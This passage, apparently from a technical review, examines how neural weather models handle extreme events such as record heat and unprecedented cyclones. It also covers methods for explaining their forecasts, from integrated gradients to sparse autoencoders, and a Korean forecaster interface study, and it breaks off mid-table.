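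The team then asked 56 forecasters from the Met Office's round-the-clock operations centre to compare DGMR with a traditional method and one of the blurring networks. Each forecaster ranked the three nowcasts for accuracy and value in 20 cases of medium or heavy rain from 2019. The nowcasts were unlabelled and in random order, next to the later radar observations. DGMR came first in 89% of the cases with rain above 5 mm an hour and 90% of those above 10 mm. In one case of heavy showers over eastern Scotland, 93% of the forecasters put it first, though the three methods had nearly the same scores on the usual measures. The team interviewed a fifth of the forecasters afterwards and concluded that realistic-looking images had not swayed them.

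The rankings were strong evidence that forecasters prefer sharp nowcasts to blurred ones, but weaker evidence of how they would use them, because a forecaster on shift can't see the next 90 minutes of radar. Later developers used the same ranking method in larger tests.

| Model | Forecasters | Cases each | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMR (2021) | 56 at the Met Office | 20 | 89–90% |
| NowcastNet (2023) | 62 across China | 15 | 71% |
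| Nowcast3D (2025) | 160 across China | 23 | 57% when they could see the outcome, 51% when they couldn't |

Each new model in the table faced stronger rivals, so the falling percentages don't show that the models got worse. DGMR was one of the rivals that NowcastNet beat. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, found that DGMR's extreme rain could move unnaturally and die out too soon. When three storms crossed eastern China in May 2021, neither DGMR nor the network the Chinese weather service was using could follow any of them two hours ahead. NowcastNet adds some physics. One part of the network moves the rain as a conserved quantity that can grow or decay, at scales of about 20 km, and a generative part then adds detail down to 1 or 2 km. Its forecasts remained useful up to three hours ahead.

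Of the three papers, only *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025) has a ranking in the table that was made without seeing the outcome. The model's lead was smaller in that ranking, though about half of the assessments still put it first. *GenONet* (2026), which describes another nowcasting model, reports that forecasts from networks trained pixel by pixel still blur into diffuse patches by two hours ahead, and that DGMR's forecasts start sharp but gradually lose coherence.

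The winning model's developers ran each of these tests, so a weather service would want to run its own. A sharp nowcast can also mislead in a way that a blurred one doesn't, because its detail shows only one plausible version of the next hour. A forecaster who looks at a single version may mistake an invented shower for a predicted one.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether neural models miss rare events, as forecasters fear. They removed the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, one of the first global neural models, then retrained it and examined its forecasts. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record, so it is out-of-distribution for a model trained on that record.

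The researchers prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- the complete data;
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data with a random quarter removed, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

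They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. (Low pressure at the centre means a strong storm, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.)

Models trained on the complete data forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. So did models trained with a random quarter of the data removed, which rules out a mere shortage of data as the cause of the errors in models trained without strong cyclones. When the models without strong cyclones started from a storm that was still weak, they deepened it for about a day, then nearly stopped as it approached 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the storm was already stronger than anything in their training data when the forecast began, they weakened it. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Almost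 all of the 255 forecasts from the models with complete data took Lee to Category 5, about a day late, whereas every forecast from the models without strong cyclones began by weakening it.

The models trained without strong cyclones were as good as the others at forecasting ordinary global weather, the tracks of strong storms and the strength of weaker ones. An office that checked only average scores would not have noticed that these models underestimated the strength of strong storms. The forecaster on shift would have seen a believable moderate hurricane, with no sign that it should have been a devastating one.

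Leaving out strong cyclones from only one ocean gave more encouraging results. Models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still forecast storms intensifying there, having learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. For three of the 13 Pacific test storms, they did about as well as models trained on complete data. But training on storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though some have equally low pressure. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while storms further from the equator get theirs from temperature contrasts, and the network seems to have learned to treat the two differently.

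How well a neural model forecasts a storm depends more on whether a similar storm has happened anywhere than on whether one has happened in the same county. This weakens the complaint of the fog forecaster who distrusted a model with "one example" for a county. It may also explain why GraphCast did well on Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, which was dynamically similar to past extremes in other regions.

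Sun and colleagues tested only one early model and one kind of storm, because training so many copies is expensive. They expect newer models to share the limitation, since developers train them in much the same way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on those models. Because real training data include Category 5 cyclones, the experiment is a warning about future storms stronger than any on record, and provides little evidence about how models will handle the next ordinary Category 5.

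### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather breaks local records far more often than global ones, which gives researchers a much larger sample. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind over 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month, at every land point outside Antarctica on a grid of about 25 km. They then looked for later values that broke these records, and in 2020 alone found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Many of these cases come from the same events, since one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

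One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole test year, the neural models had lower errors for wind, and all but Pangu-Weather had lower errors for temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model beat all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller beyond day five. Results were similar for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis.

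The further the weather went past the old record, the more the neural models underestimated how extreme it would be. Their error grew almost linearly, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The models also forecast too few records. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, says in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

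Scoring models only on days when a record fell would favor a model that forecast record heat every day, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on cases selected by what was forecast instead of what happened, and with measures that count false alarms. The physics-based model still performed better.

In an October 2026 reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued that the earlier study had compared different kinds of forecast. The neural models had been trained on squared error, so each of their forecasts estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. The physics-based forecast is a single possible outcome, which can overshoot or undershoot. To compare the same kind of forecast, they tested two neural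 ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen (the operational GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (FGN), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one that the probabilities implied, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
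| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The last column should be 1 if the probabilities are calibrated. The physics-based ensemble underestimated the chance of record heat. The statistical correction, of a kind many services apply, reduced the number of missed records but overestimated that chance. Both neural ensembles were close to calibrated. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all of ECMWF's forecasts from 36 and 12 hours before, while the neural ensembles still gave a good chance of temperatures near the observed one. They weren't better everywhere, since their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

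The ranking depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned both neural models. ERA5 has 622,799 records for 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When the researchers used ERA5, most of the neural advantage disappeared, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble did better. When they used 5,778 weather stations, the neural ensembles led again, though by less. At the stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in the neural ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Some misses are unavoidable because a thermometer measures one spot, while a grid point represents an area about 25 km across.

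Zhang and colleagues had predicted that neural ensembles would probably struggle with records too, because they learn from the same history. The reply by Wessel and colleagues is good evidence that, for heat, they don't struggle more than the physics-based ensemble does. It doesn't show that the cap on their forecasts has gone. A record in London is an ordinary summer day in Seville, so a network may have learned from many examples of such heat, and the fine-tuning data may have included some heat beyond the 1979–2017 range. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable. They didn't test record cold or wind, and they leave open whether neural models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rain. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble since 2022.

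Forecasters can get a good idea of how hot the hottest day could be from a neural ensemble, but not from a single neural forecast.

### Winds, pressures and missing quantities

In a physics-based model, the equations tie wind to pressure. Around a tropical cyclone, above the lowest kilometre or so, the two come close to a condition called gradient-wind balance:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

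$Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the speed of the wind circling it, $g$ gravity and $f$ a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the pull required to keep the circling wind on its curved path. Anyone with the forecast fields can calculate the wind from the pressure and compare it with the forecast wind.

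Sun and colleagues compared the winds FourCastNet forecast in cyclones with the winds implied by its pressure forecasts. The two didn't match within about 200 km of the centre, and the wind implied by the pressure peaked too far out. Models trained on complete data forecast strong cyclones far better than models trained without them, but their winds and pressures were no more consistent. The lack of balance between wind and pressure therefore probably didn't cause the second group's failure, and forcing a network to respect that balance might not help it forecast unprecedented storms. Bröcker and colleagues cite similar findings for other early models, which had good error scores but represented the atmosphere's physical balances poorly.

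Newer models do better on at least one physical relationship, the tendency of storms with stronger winds to have lower central pressure. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a rank correlation, which would be −1 if stronger winds always came with lower pressure. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, because a model could pass it and still give the wrong wind for a particular pressure. FGN's result is still surprising, because its training scored each variable at each place separately and never rewarded it for getting the combination right.

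Some errors are easier to spot, such as the physically impossible negative rainfall that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues mention in neural forecasts. An office can set such values to zero, but a forecaster who has seen minus 1 mm on a map may reasonably question the rest of the map. Physics-based models have flaws too, and even established ones have trouble keeping their energy budgets closed.

Neural models also leave out information that forecasters use. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, ECMWF's neural model described the atmosphere at 13 levels and in six-hour steps, while the centre's physics-based model used 137 levels and steps of seven and a half minutes. Only about three of the 13 levels lie in the lowest 1.5 km, where fog and low cloud form, so a forecaster can't tell from the output whether a shallow layer of moist air will survive until morning. A short thunderstorm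 may begin and end between two steps. Many neural models lack cloud cover at separate heights, sea ice, or the exchange of heat between ground and air.

Developers could add more of these, and the German service's neural model already works in three-hour steps on a 13 km grid. Hybrid models solve the problem by keeping a physics-based model that computes its full set of fields.

### Tropical cyclones that are too weak

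Early neural models forecast the paths of tropical cyclones well but their strength badly. Blurring is a likely cause, because a cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. It is probably not the only cause, because the newer ensembles blur less and have not solved the problem.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested recent neural ensembles on 178 cyclones of hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. In the 2025 storms, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, by similar amounts. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

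The training data are probably part of the reason. ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones by more than either neural model does. The developers had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger storms, but the models' winds and pressures still looked more like ERA5's. The researchers don't treat this resemblance as proof of the cause. A third model, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, had a smaller weak bias than GenCast for the first six days in the 2021–2023 storms. But its overall scores around the storms were worse, and a small average bias can hide large errors that cancel out.

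This may be the easiest fault for a forecaster to work around, because the error nearly always has the same sign and the forecaster can take the storm's path from a neural model and its strength from another source. But a program that automatically calculated damage or storm-surge heights from the neural winds would underestimate both unless someone corrected the winds first.

### Corrupted or manipulated input

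Bad data can also cause errors in a neural model. The quality control behind the analysis helps protect both neural and physics-based models that start from one, but a prototype like ECMWF's AI-DOP, which doesn't use an analysis, would depend more on its own checks.

Neural models may also do worse with accurate data if it differs from the data they trained on. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the Canadian and US neural models did better from day three to day seven when they started from ECMWF's analysis instead of their own centre's. That may be because ECMWF's analysis is more accurate, or because the models had trained on ECMWF data and do best with similar input.

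*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) considers deliberate interference. An attacker might tamper with the training data, so that the model learns something false, or with the input to a particular forecast. The paper identifies possible motives in commodity trading, insurance and property prices, all of which respond to weather or climate predictions. It also stresses that nobody has observed such an attack on an operational system, and that one would take a lot of expertise and sustained effort.

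The proposed defences against manipulated data are mostly ordinary, such as controlling access, protecting the data's integrity, watching for anomalies and hiring people to look for weaknesses. Developers can also train the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. For now, this is a risk for security staff to manage and a poor reason for forecasters to doubt the model's current forecast.

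### Severe weather that neural models forecast better

Neural models have had clear successes in dangerous weather besides record heat. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN gave better probability forecasts of cyclone position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. Its advantage was larger around the storms than over the whole globe, the opposite of what one would expect if neural models were good only at ordinary weather. The test covered only cyclones that formed, so it did not measure false alarms.

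Other results on cyclone tracks are more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which the US physics-based ensemble beat neural ensembles. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues reported that neural models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on that summer's Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke records by very large margins.

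This evidence supports some of the forecasters' fears better than others. Their worry about rare and extreme events is justified for cyclone strength and for any single forecast from a model trained on squared error, but present evidence contradicts it for record heat in neural ensembles. The fear about relying on a model outside the range of its training data has the best support, because Sun and colleagues produced that failure under controlled conditions. None of these researchers measured how much forecasts jump from one run to the next, so the 2024 ratings from the US testbed remain the main evidence on that.

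One fog forecaster had worried about implausible answers outside that range. In the withheld-cyclone experiment, a few forecasts became unstable and broke down. Far more often, the forecasts were plausible but much too mild, an error that is harder to catch on a busy shift than an absurd forecast.

Comparing several neural models may not reveal errors in forecasts of record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues found that the neural models tended to be wrong about the same records, possibly because they were all trained on ERA5. If GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi all forecast a hot day short of the record while the physics-based model forecasts a new record, the three neural forecasts together are closer to one independent forecast than to three.

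## Methods for explaining a neural forecast

When a neural model forecasts a flood and all the other guidance shows a dry night, the forecaster may want to know which inputs mattered, such as the moist air over the sea or the low pressure to the west. A developer may want to know what the network represents internally, for example whether some part of it responds only to hurricanes. Both may want to know whether the forecast depends on its inputs in the way that physics predicts.

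Researchers apply most explanation methods to a network after training it. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a small decision tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys both approaches. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second, a scheme that predicts when typhoons will strengthen rapidly by counting how many of twelve conditions are within a favourable range. A forecaster can see at once which conditions produced the score, but cannot read GraphCast's 37 million weights that way.

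### Integrated gradients

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. One widely used method is integrated gradients, which three Google researchers published in 2017. The user first picks a single number to explain, $F$, such as tomorrow's rain in one valley. The user then picks a baseline, $x'$, which is a second input to compare with the real one, $x$. The score for input $i$ is

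$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real weather. At each point, the derivative measures how much the forecast changes for a small change in input $i$. The integral averages these derivatives, and the method multiplies the average by the total change in that input.

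A hypothetical model forecasts rain in millimetres by multiplying two inputs, moisture and lift (how fast the air is rising). Today moisture is 6 and lift is 5, so the forecast is 30 mm. The baseline is an ordinary day with moisture 2 and lift 1, which gives 2 mm.

| α | Moisture | Lift | Rain (mm) | Extra rain per unit of moisture | Extra rain per unit of lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
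| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The average effect is 3 mm per unit of moisture and 4 mm per unit of lift. Both inputs rose by 4, so moisture scores 12 mm and lift 16 mm. Together they make 28 mm, exactly the difference between today's forecast and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for any network with well-behaved derivatives:

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

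The scores add up to the difference between the two forecasts because, by the chain rule, the forecast changes at each step by the sum of the inputs' changes times their derivatives. Scores based only on the derivatives at today's weather would not add up. Those derivatives are 5 and 6, which would give scores of 20 and 24 mm, a total of 44 mm when the difference is 28 mm. Derivatives at today's weather can also be misleadingly small. If a model's predicted rain levels off once the air is very moist, the derivative for moisture there is close to zero, although moisture is the reason for the rain.

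The scores depend on the baseline. Suppose the forecaster instead asks why today's forecast is wetter than yesterday's 10 mm. Yesterday moisture was 2 and lift was already 5, so the method gives moisture all of the extra 20 mm and lift none. Both sets of scores are correct, each for its own baseline.

Higgs and colleagues describe a network that estimates the global average temperature from a temperature map. The scores highlighted the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was zero. When the baseline was the climate of 1850–1880, they highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, the places that had made 2022 warmer than that period.

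Weather has no natural baseline. A map with zero pressure everywhere would mean there was no atmosphere, and an average over decades has no storms, unlike any actual day. The maps between the baseline and the input can be just as unrealistic. If yesterday's map, used as the baseline, has a storm over Ireland and today's has it over Denmark, the halfway map has two storms of half strength. The network never trained on such maps, so its derivatives there may mean little.

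Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, applied the method to Aurora, Microsoft's neural weather model. Their example is a forecast of humidity over Zurich, about 1,500 m above sea level, on a July day in 2024. Warm air southeast of the city raised the predicted humidity, and temperatures near Lyon lowered it. For a forecast further ahead, the most important inputs lay upwind of Zurich, over western France and northern Spain. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes, highlighted similar areas for the shorter-range forecast. Koprolin and colleagues caution that such agreement isn't enough to establish a physical mechanism.

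They also checked how closely the scores add up, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The discrepancy was about 1% or less in most cases. That rules out a careless calculation, but the scores would add up just as well with a meaningless baseline.

Another popular method, SHAP, switches inputs from their baseline values to their real ones in every possible order and credits each input with the average change it causes. In the two-input model, raising moisture first adds 4 mm and raising it second adds 20 mm, so its credit is 12 mm, the same as before. The exact calculation needs every combination of inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, so researchers use approximations. Many of these treat the inputs as independent, and so test the network on weather that can't occur, such as a hurricane's winds with no low pressure at the centre.

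### Sensitivity and cyclone Xynthia

Sensitivity analysis uses the derivatives at the real weather, so it needs no baseline. It shows which small changes to the analysis would change the forecast most, but does not divide the forecast into contributions. Meteorologists have long done this for physics-based models with a companion program called an adjoint, which works backwards from a chosen feature of the forecast to the starting conditions. They use it to diagnose bad forecasts and to decide where extra measurements would help most. Writing an adjoint for a physics-based model takes a lot of work, but getting the derivatives of a neural model takes little extra work because training already requires the same kind of calculation.

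Researchers can therefore compare neural and physics-based models directly. Jorge Baño-Medina and colleagues did so in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) for Xynthia, a storm that flooded parts of the French coast in February 2010. They chose the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay as the output and traced it back through COAMPS, a US Navy physics-based model, and SFNO, a neural one. In both models, the main cause of the storm's strengthening was the same narrow filament of moist air, according to Higgs and colleagues. The patterns for temperature and north–south wind were also very similar, though the neural model's were smoother.

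A forecaster would have recognised the moist air feeding the cyclone in the neural model's map. This is good evidence, at least for this storm, against the suspicion that neural models only exploit coincidences in the data.

Higgs and colleagues also report a less favorable comparison, a 2026 study in which Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast and a hybrid model, NeuralGCM, with a physics-based model. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too high. Part of its sensitivity stayed where the researchers had placed the disturbance, and the structure they expected upwind was missing. NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one level of the atmosphere to the next. The derivatives were numerically exact, so the errors came from what the networks had learned. A physics-based adjoint is also approximate, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold error.

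Sensitivities can also show how much a forecast depends on each kind of measurement. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies sensitivities to GraphDOP, a network that, like ECMWF's AI-DOP, forecasts directly from observations. One of its maps traces a 12-hour temperature forecast for the remote Kerguelen islands back to individual readings from a satellite instrument. Higgs and colleagues report that the patterns made physical sense and that the method ranked the types of observation sensibly. This is one of the few ways to find out which data a model relies on when it uses no analysis.

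After a failed forecast, reviewers could use the same tools to see whether a better analysis of the starting conditions would have given a better forecast. Vonich and Hakim used derivatives through GraphCast to adjust the starting conditions, which reduced errors ten days ahead by 86%. This calculation requires the outcome, so it can't help the forecaster on shift. Mahendran and colleagues also caution that one prediction can have several valid explanations, and they advise against using scores from such explanations alone to decide how much to spend on an observing system.

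### Similar cases from the past

Forecasters often compare current rain with storms they remember. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, based an explanation method on that habit. They worked with Korea's weather service because they thought AI specialists had designed most explanations for their own use. The method explains a neural network that forecasts rain over Korea one to six hours ahead, mostly from the last hour of radar images.

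The researchers first labelled past rain with its cause, such as a stationary front or air rising over mountains, using the weather service's own reports. They then trained a simple classifier for each cause to estimate, from the network's internal numbers, the probability that the cause is present. Finally, a search finds the three past cases whose internal numbers are closest to tonight's, and the forecaster sees each case with its five most probable causes. This is concept-based explanation, because it uses categories that forecasters already have.

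For an east-west band of heavy summer rain, the tool highlighted a stationary front and the edge of the North Pacific high-pressure system, a combination a Korean forecaster would recognise.

The search was less reliable than this example suggests. On average, just under half of the three retrieved cases had a matching label (a precision of 0.467). Using all 1.65 million internal numbers gave almost the same precision, 0.471, but took 6.8 seconds per search instead of 1.5. The mismatches may occur because the network groups storms by something other than their cause, or because the labels are too coarse, since one rain area can have several causes.

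Similar cases also give an incomplete explanation, because they show which past storms the network represents in a similar way but not how it gets from that representation to a forecast of 30 mm an hour. To address this, the researchers calculated a separate score by nudging the network's internal numbers towards a concept and counting how often the forecast for a given rain category rose.

### Weather features inside the network

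Other researchers look for concepts without labelling any first. They can't rely on inspecting single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool from language model research, to GraphCast. GraphCast holds 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe and updates them in 16 layers. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the 512 numbers from a dictionary of 4,096 patterns, or features, with at most 32 active at any point. The limit makes each feature more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing.

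One feature in the eighth layer became active at tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. MacMillan and Ouellette scored it against hand-marked cyclone maps. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.48, equivalent to a critical success index of about 0.32. The best single neuron had an F1 score of 0.01. The feature followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021.

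A feature could track hurricanes without affecting the forecast. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette raised or lowered the feature by up to half at every step of a ten-day forecast of Ida. The hurricane strengthened when they raised the feature and weakened when they lowered it, but it kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Only the largest increase produced an impossible, runaway storm. With moderate changes, the winds and pressures stayed close to gradient-wind balance, which Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's cyclones violated. This is strong evidence that GraphCast uses the feature to set a cyclone's strength. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the feature itself encodes how cyclones work or later layers restore the balance.

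They also found features that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. The evidence is only a correlation, and anything seasonal will correlate with sea ice to some degree. As a control, they repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, which come from the weather data, but were mostly active over fixed regions of the globe. Some features of the trained network were artefacts that were active at points of its internal grid regardless of the weather. Knowing this is useful to developers, who may want to redesign the grid.

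In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) modified the autoencoder so that each feature learns its own response curve, and applied it to a small neural model called SONNY. The modified autoencoder used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for the standard design. One feature responded to heatwaves in western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record-breaking heatwave there. The closest match in the standard design was over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both designs located the storm to within 3 degrees.

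Cheon added the heatwave feature to the network's internal activations, which raised the one-day temperature forecast by an average of 1.4°C across Europe and by more than 3°C in parts of France and Spain. The test covered only one layer of one model, on the five days of a single heatwave. Comparing these results with changes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the warming is specific to the feature.

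It is harder to tell how much these features reflect the weather model itself and how much they reflect the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Each autoencoder had a different feature that followed cyclones' positions, and the typical F1 scores of these features ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. In one autoencoder, the feature that best located cyclones wasn't the one that best matched their pressure pattern.

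The overall arrangement did recur. Several features together encoded each property of a cyclone, and a few encoded both position and pressure. In the deeper layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its current position. GraphCast therefore does hold information on cyclones in a repeatable form, but a display showing a forecaster "the cyclone feature is active" would depend partly on which autoencoder the developers trained.

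Two other studies looked more directly at models' internal numbers. In a talk at an ECMWF workshop, Beylich and colleagues turned a neural model's intermediate layers back into weather maps. The first layers gave a rough guess and later ones added smaller details, while the winds moved closer to the balance with pressure found in the real atmosphere. Richards and Balan, in *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, found that Aurora's first stage clearly separates land from sea and moderate heat or cold from severe. It was worse at distinguishing the rarest temperatures, for which a forecaster would most want reassurance.

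### A test with a known answer

It is hard to mark an explanation right or wrong because nobody has the correct one for a real forecast. Higgs and colleagues got round this with a system small enough to solve. Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection has only three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The test system is chaotic, like the weather. Its path loops around one of two lobes before crossing to the other, and a tiny change near the crossing can determine which lobe comes next. The researchers trained a small network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, with a typical error below 1%. They applied seven explanation methods to the network and compared the results with references calculated from the system's equations alone.

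The methods fell into three groups: plain sensitivities, sensitivities multiplied by the input's value, and methods with a chosen baseline, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. The researchers built a reference for each group. Almost all the methods agreed well with their own reference, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in the size of the scores. The exception was a method that counts only the evidence in favour of an output. Correlations with a reference built for another group were only 0.19 to 0.33, so two maps that disagree may both be right, and a forecaster who sees one without knowing the method could easily misread it.

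They also found that the explanations matched the physics least in the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the influences wrong and still forecast well. Near the crossing its forecasts were worse, but it had to get the influences roughly right to forecast at all. Plain sensitivities are derivatives that describe exactly how the network responds to a small change, so a mismatch between them and the physics is a fault in the network.

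If the same is true of weather models, a good score in settled weather is weak evidence that a model has learned how storms develop. Higgs and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this on an operational model. Their model has three inputs, while a global model has hundreds of millions.

### Unfaithful, unreadable and misleading explanations

An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the network produced its output. The best-known warning about this came from image recognition, in the 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and drew the explanation maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps had been tracing edges in the picture, although people had thought they showed the network's reasoning.

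Integrated gradients can be misleading on weather maps. The method multiplies by the change in each input, so a deep low can stand out simply because its pressure is far from the baseline. Koprolin and colleagues ran the randomisation check on Aurora, and the learned patterns disappeared, as they should. They describe the check as necessary but not a full diagnosis.

Another common test is to change the inputs with the highest scores and check whether the forecast changes more than when other inputs are changed. This is awkward for weather because removing the humidity from a storm would also change its winds and temperatures. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically linked groups of variables together.

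A faithful explanation can still be unreadable. An attribution for a single number in a global forecast consists of a separate world map for each variable at each height, and a forecaster with a deadline can't study them all. Adding the maps together makes them easier to read but loses information. In the Lorenz system, the totals correctly showed that $y$ was the most important input, but not that it mattered mostly through its effect on $z$, or whether it raised or lowered each output. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since somebody has to work out what each of 4,096 features means, and MacMillan and Ouellette could not interpret all of those they examined.

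The third failure, a faithful explanation that makes a wrong forecast look sound, is the most dangerous for a forecaster on shift. Suppose a model forecasts only a moderate hurricane because its training data contained no stronger ones, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. An attribution map might highlight the warm sea and the low pressure at the storm's centre, just as a meteorologist would expect. The map could accurately show which inputs the model relied on even if the forecast winds were 60 km/h too weak.

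Forecasters may be especially open to this, since those Cains and colleagues interviewed began by checking whether new guidance matched their own picture of a storm. They might also reject a correct forecast of an unusual storm because the map that came with it looked strange.

None of these studies measured whether a plausible map makes forecasters rely more on a wrong forecast. An experiment could test this by giving forecasters a mix of good and bad neural forecasts, half of them with explanations, and counting how many of each kind they reject. If the explanations helped, forecasters would reject more of the bad forecasts without rejecting more of the good ones. Asking whether they trust the model more would not be enough, because a misleading map could also raise trust.

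## A test of explanations with Korean forecasters

From April 2022 to April 2023, researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) worked with the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, the research institute of Korea's weather service, on an interface that explains the forecasts of the institute's neural rain model. Four of the service's forecasters then tried it and answered a survey. Their paper, *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, first appeared in 2023. It shows which explanations the forecasters thought they would use, but not whether any explanation helped them spot a bad forecast.

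Forecasters at the service already have too much data to look at. The service produces an average of 2.2 terabytes a day for its forecasts, and the researchers' long-term aim was to give forecasters what they need on a single map.

### The rain model

The model is a nowcasting network. Its main input is seven radar images taken ten minutes apart over the past hour. It also receives the date and the latitude and longitude of each point, but no wind, temperature or humidity data. For every point on the map and each of the next six hours, it predicts no rain (under 1 mm an hour), light rain (1 to 10 mm) or heavy rain (over 10 mm).

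The table compares its F1 scores with those of MetNet, a neural rain model from Google. The researchers took the figures from earlier work.

| Hours ahead | Any rain over 1 mm an hour | Heavy rain | Heavy rain, MetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
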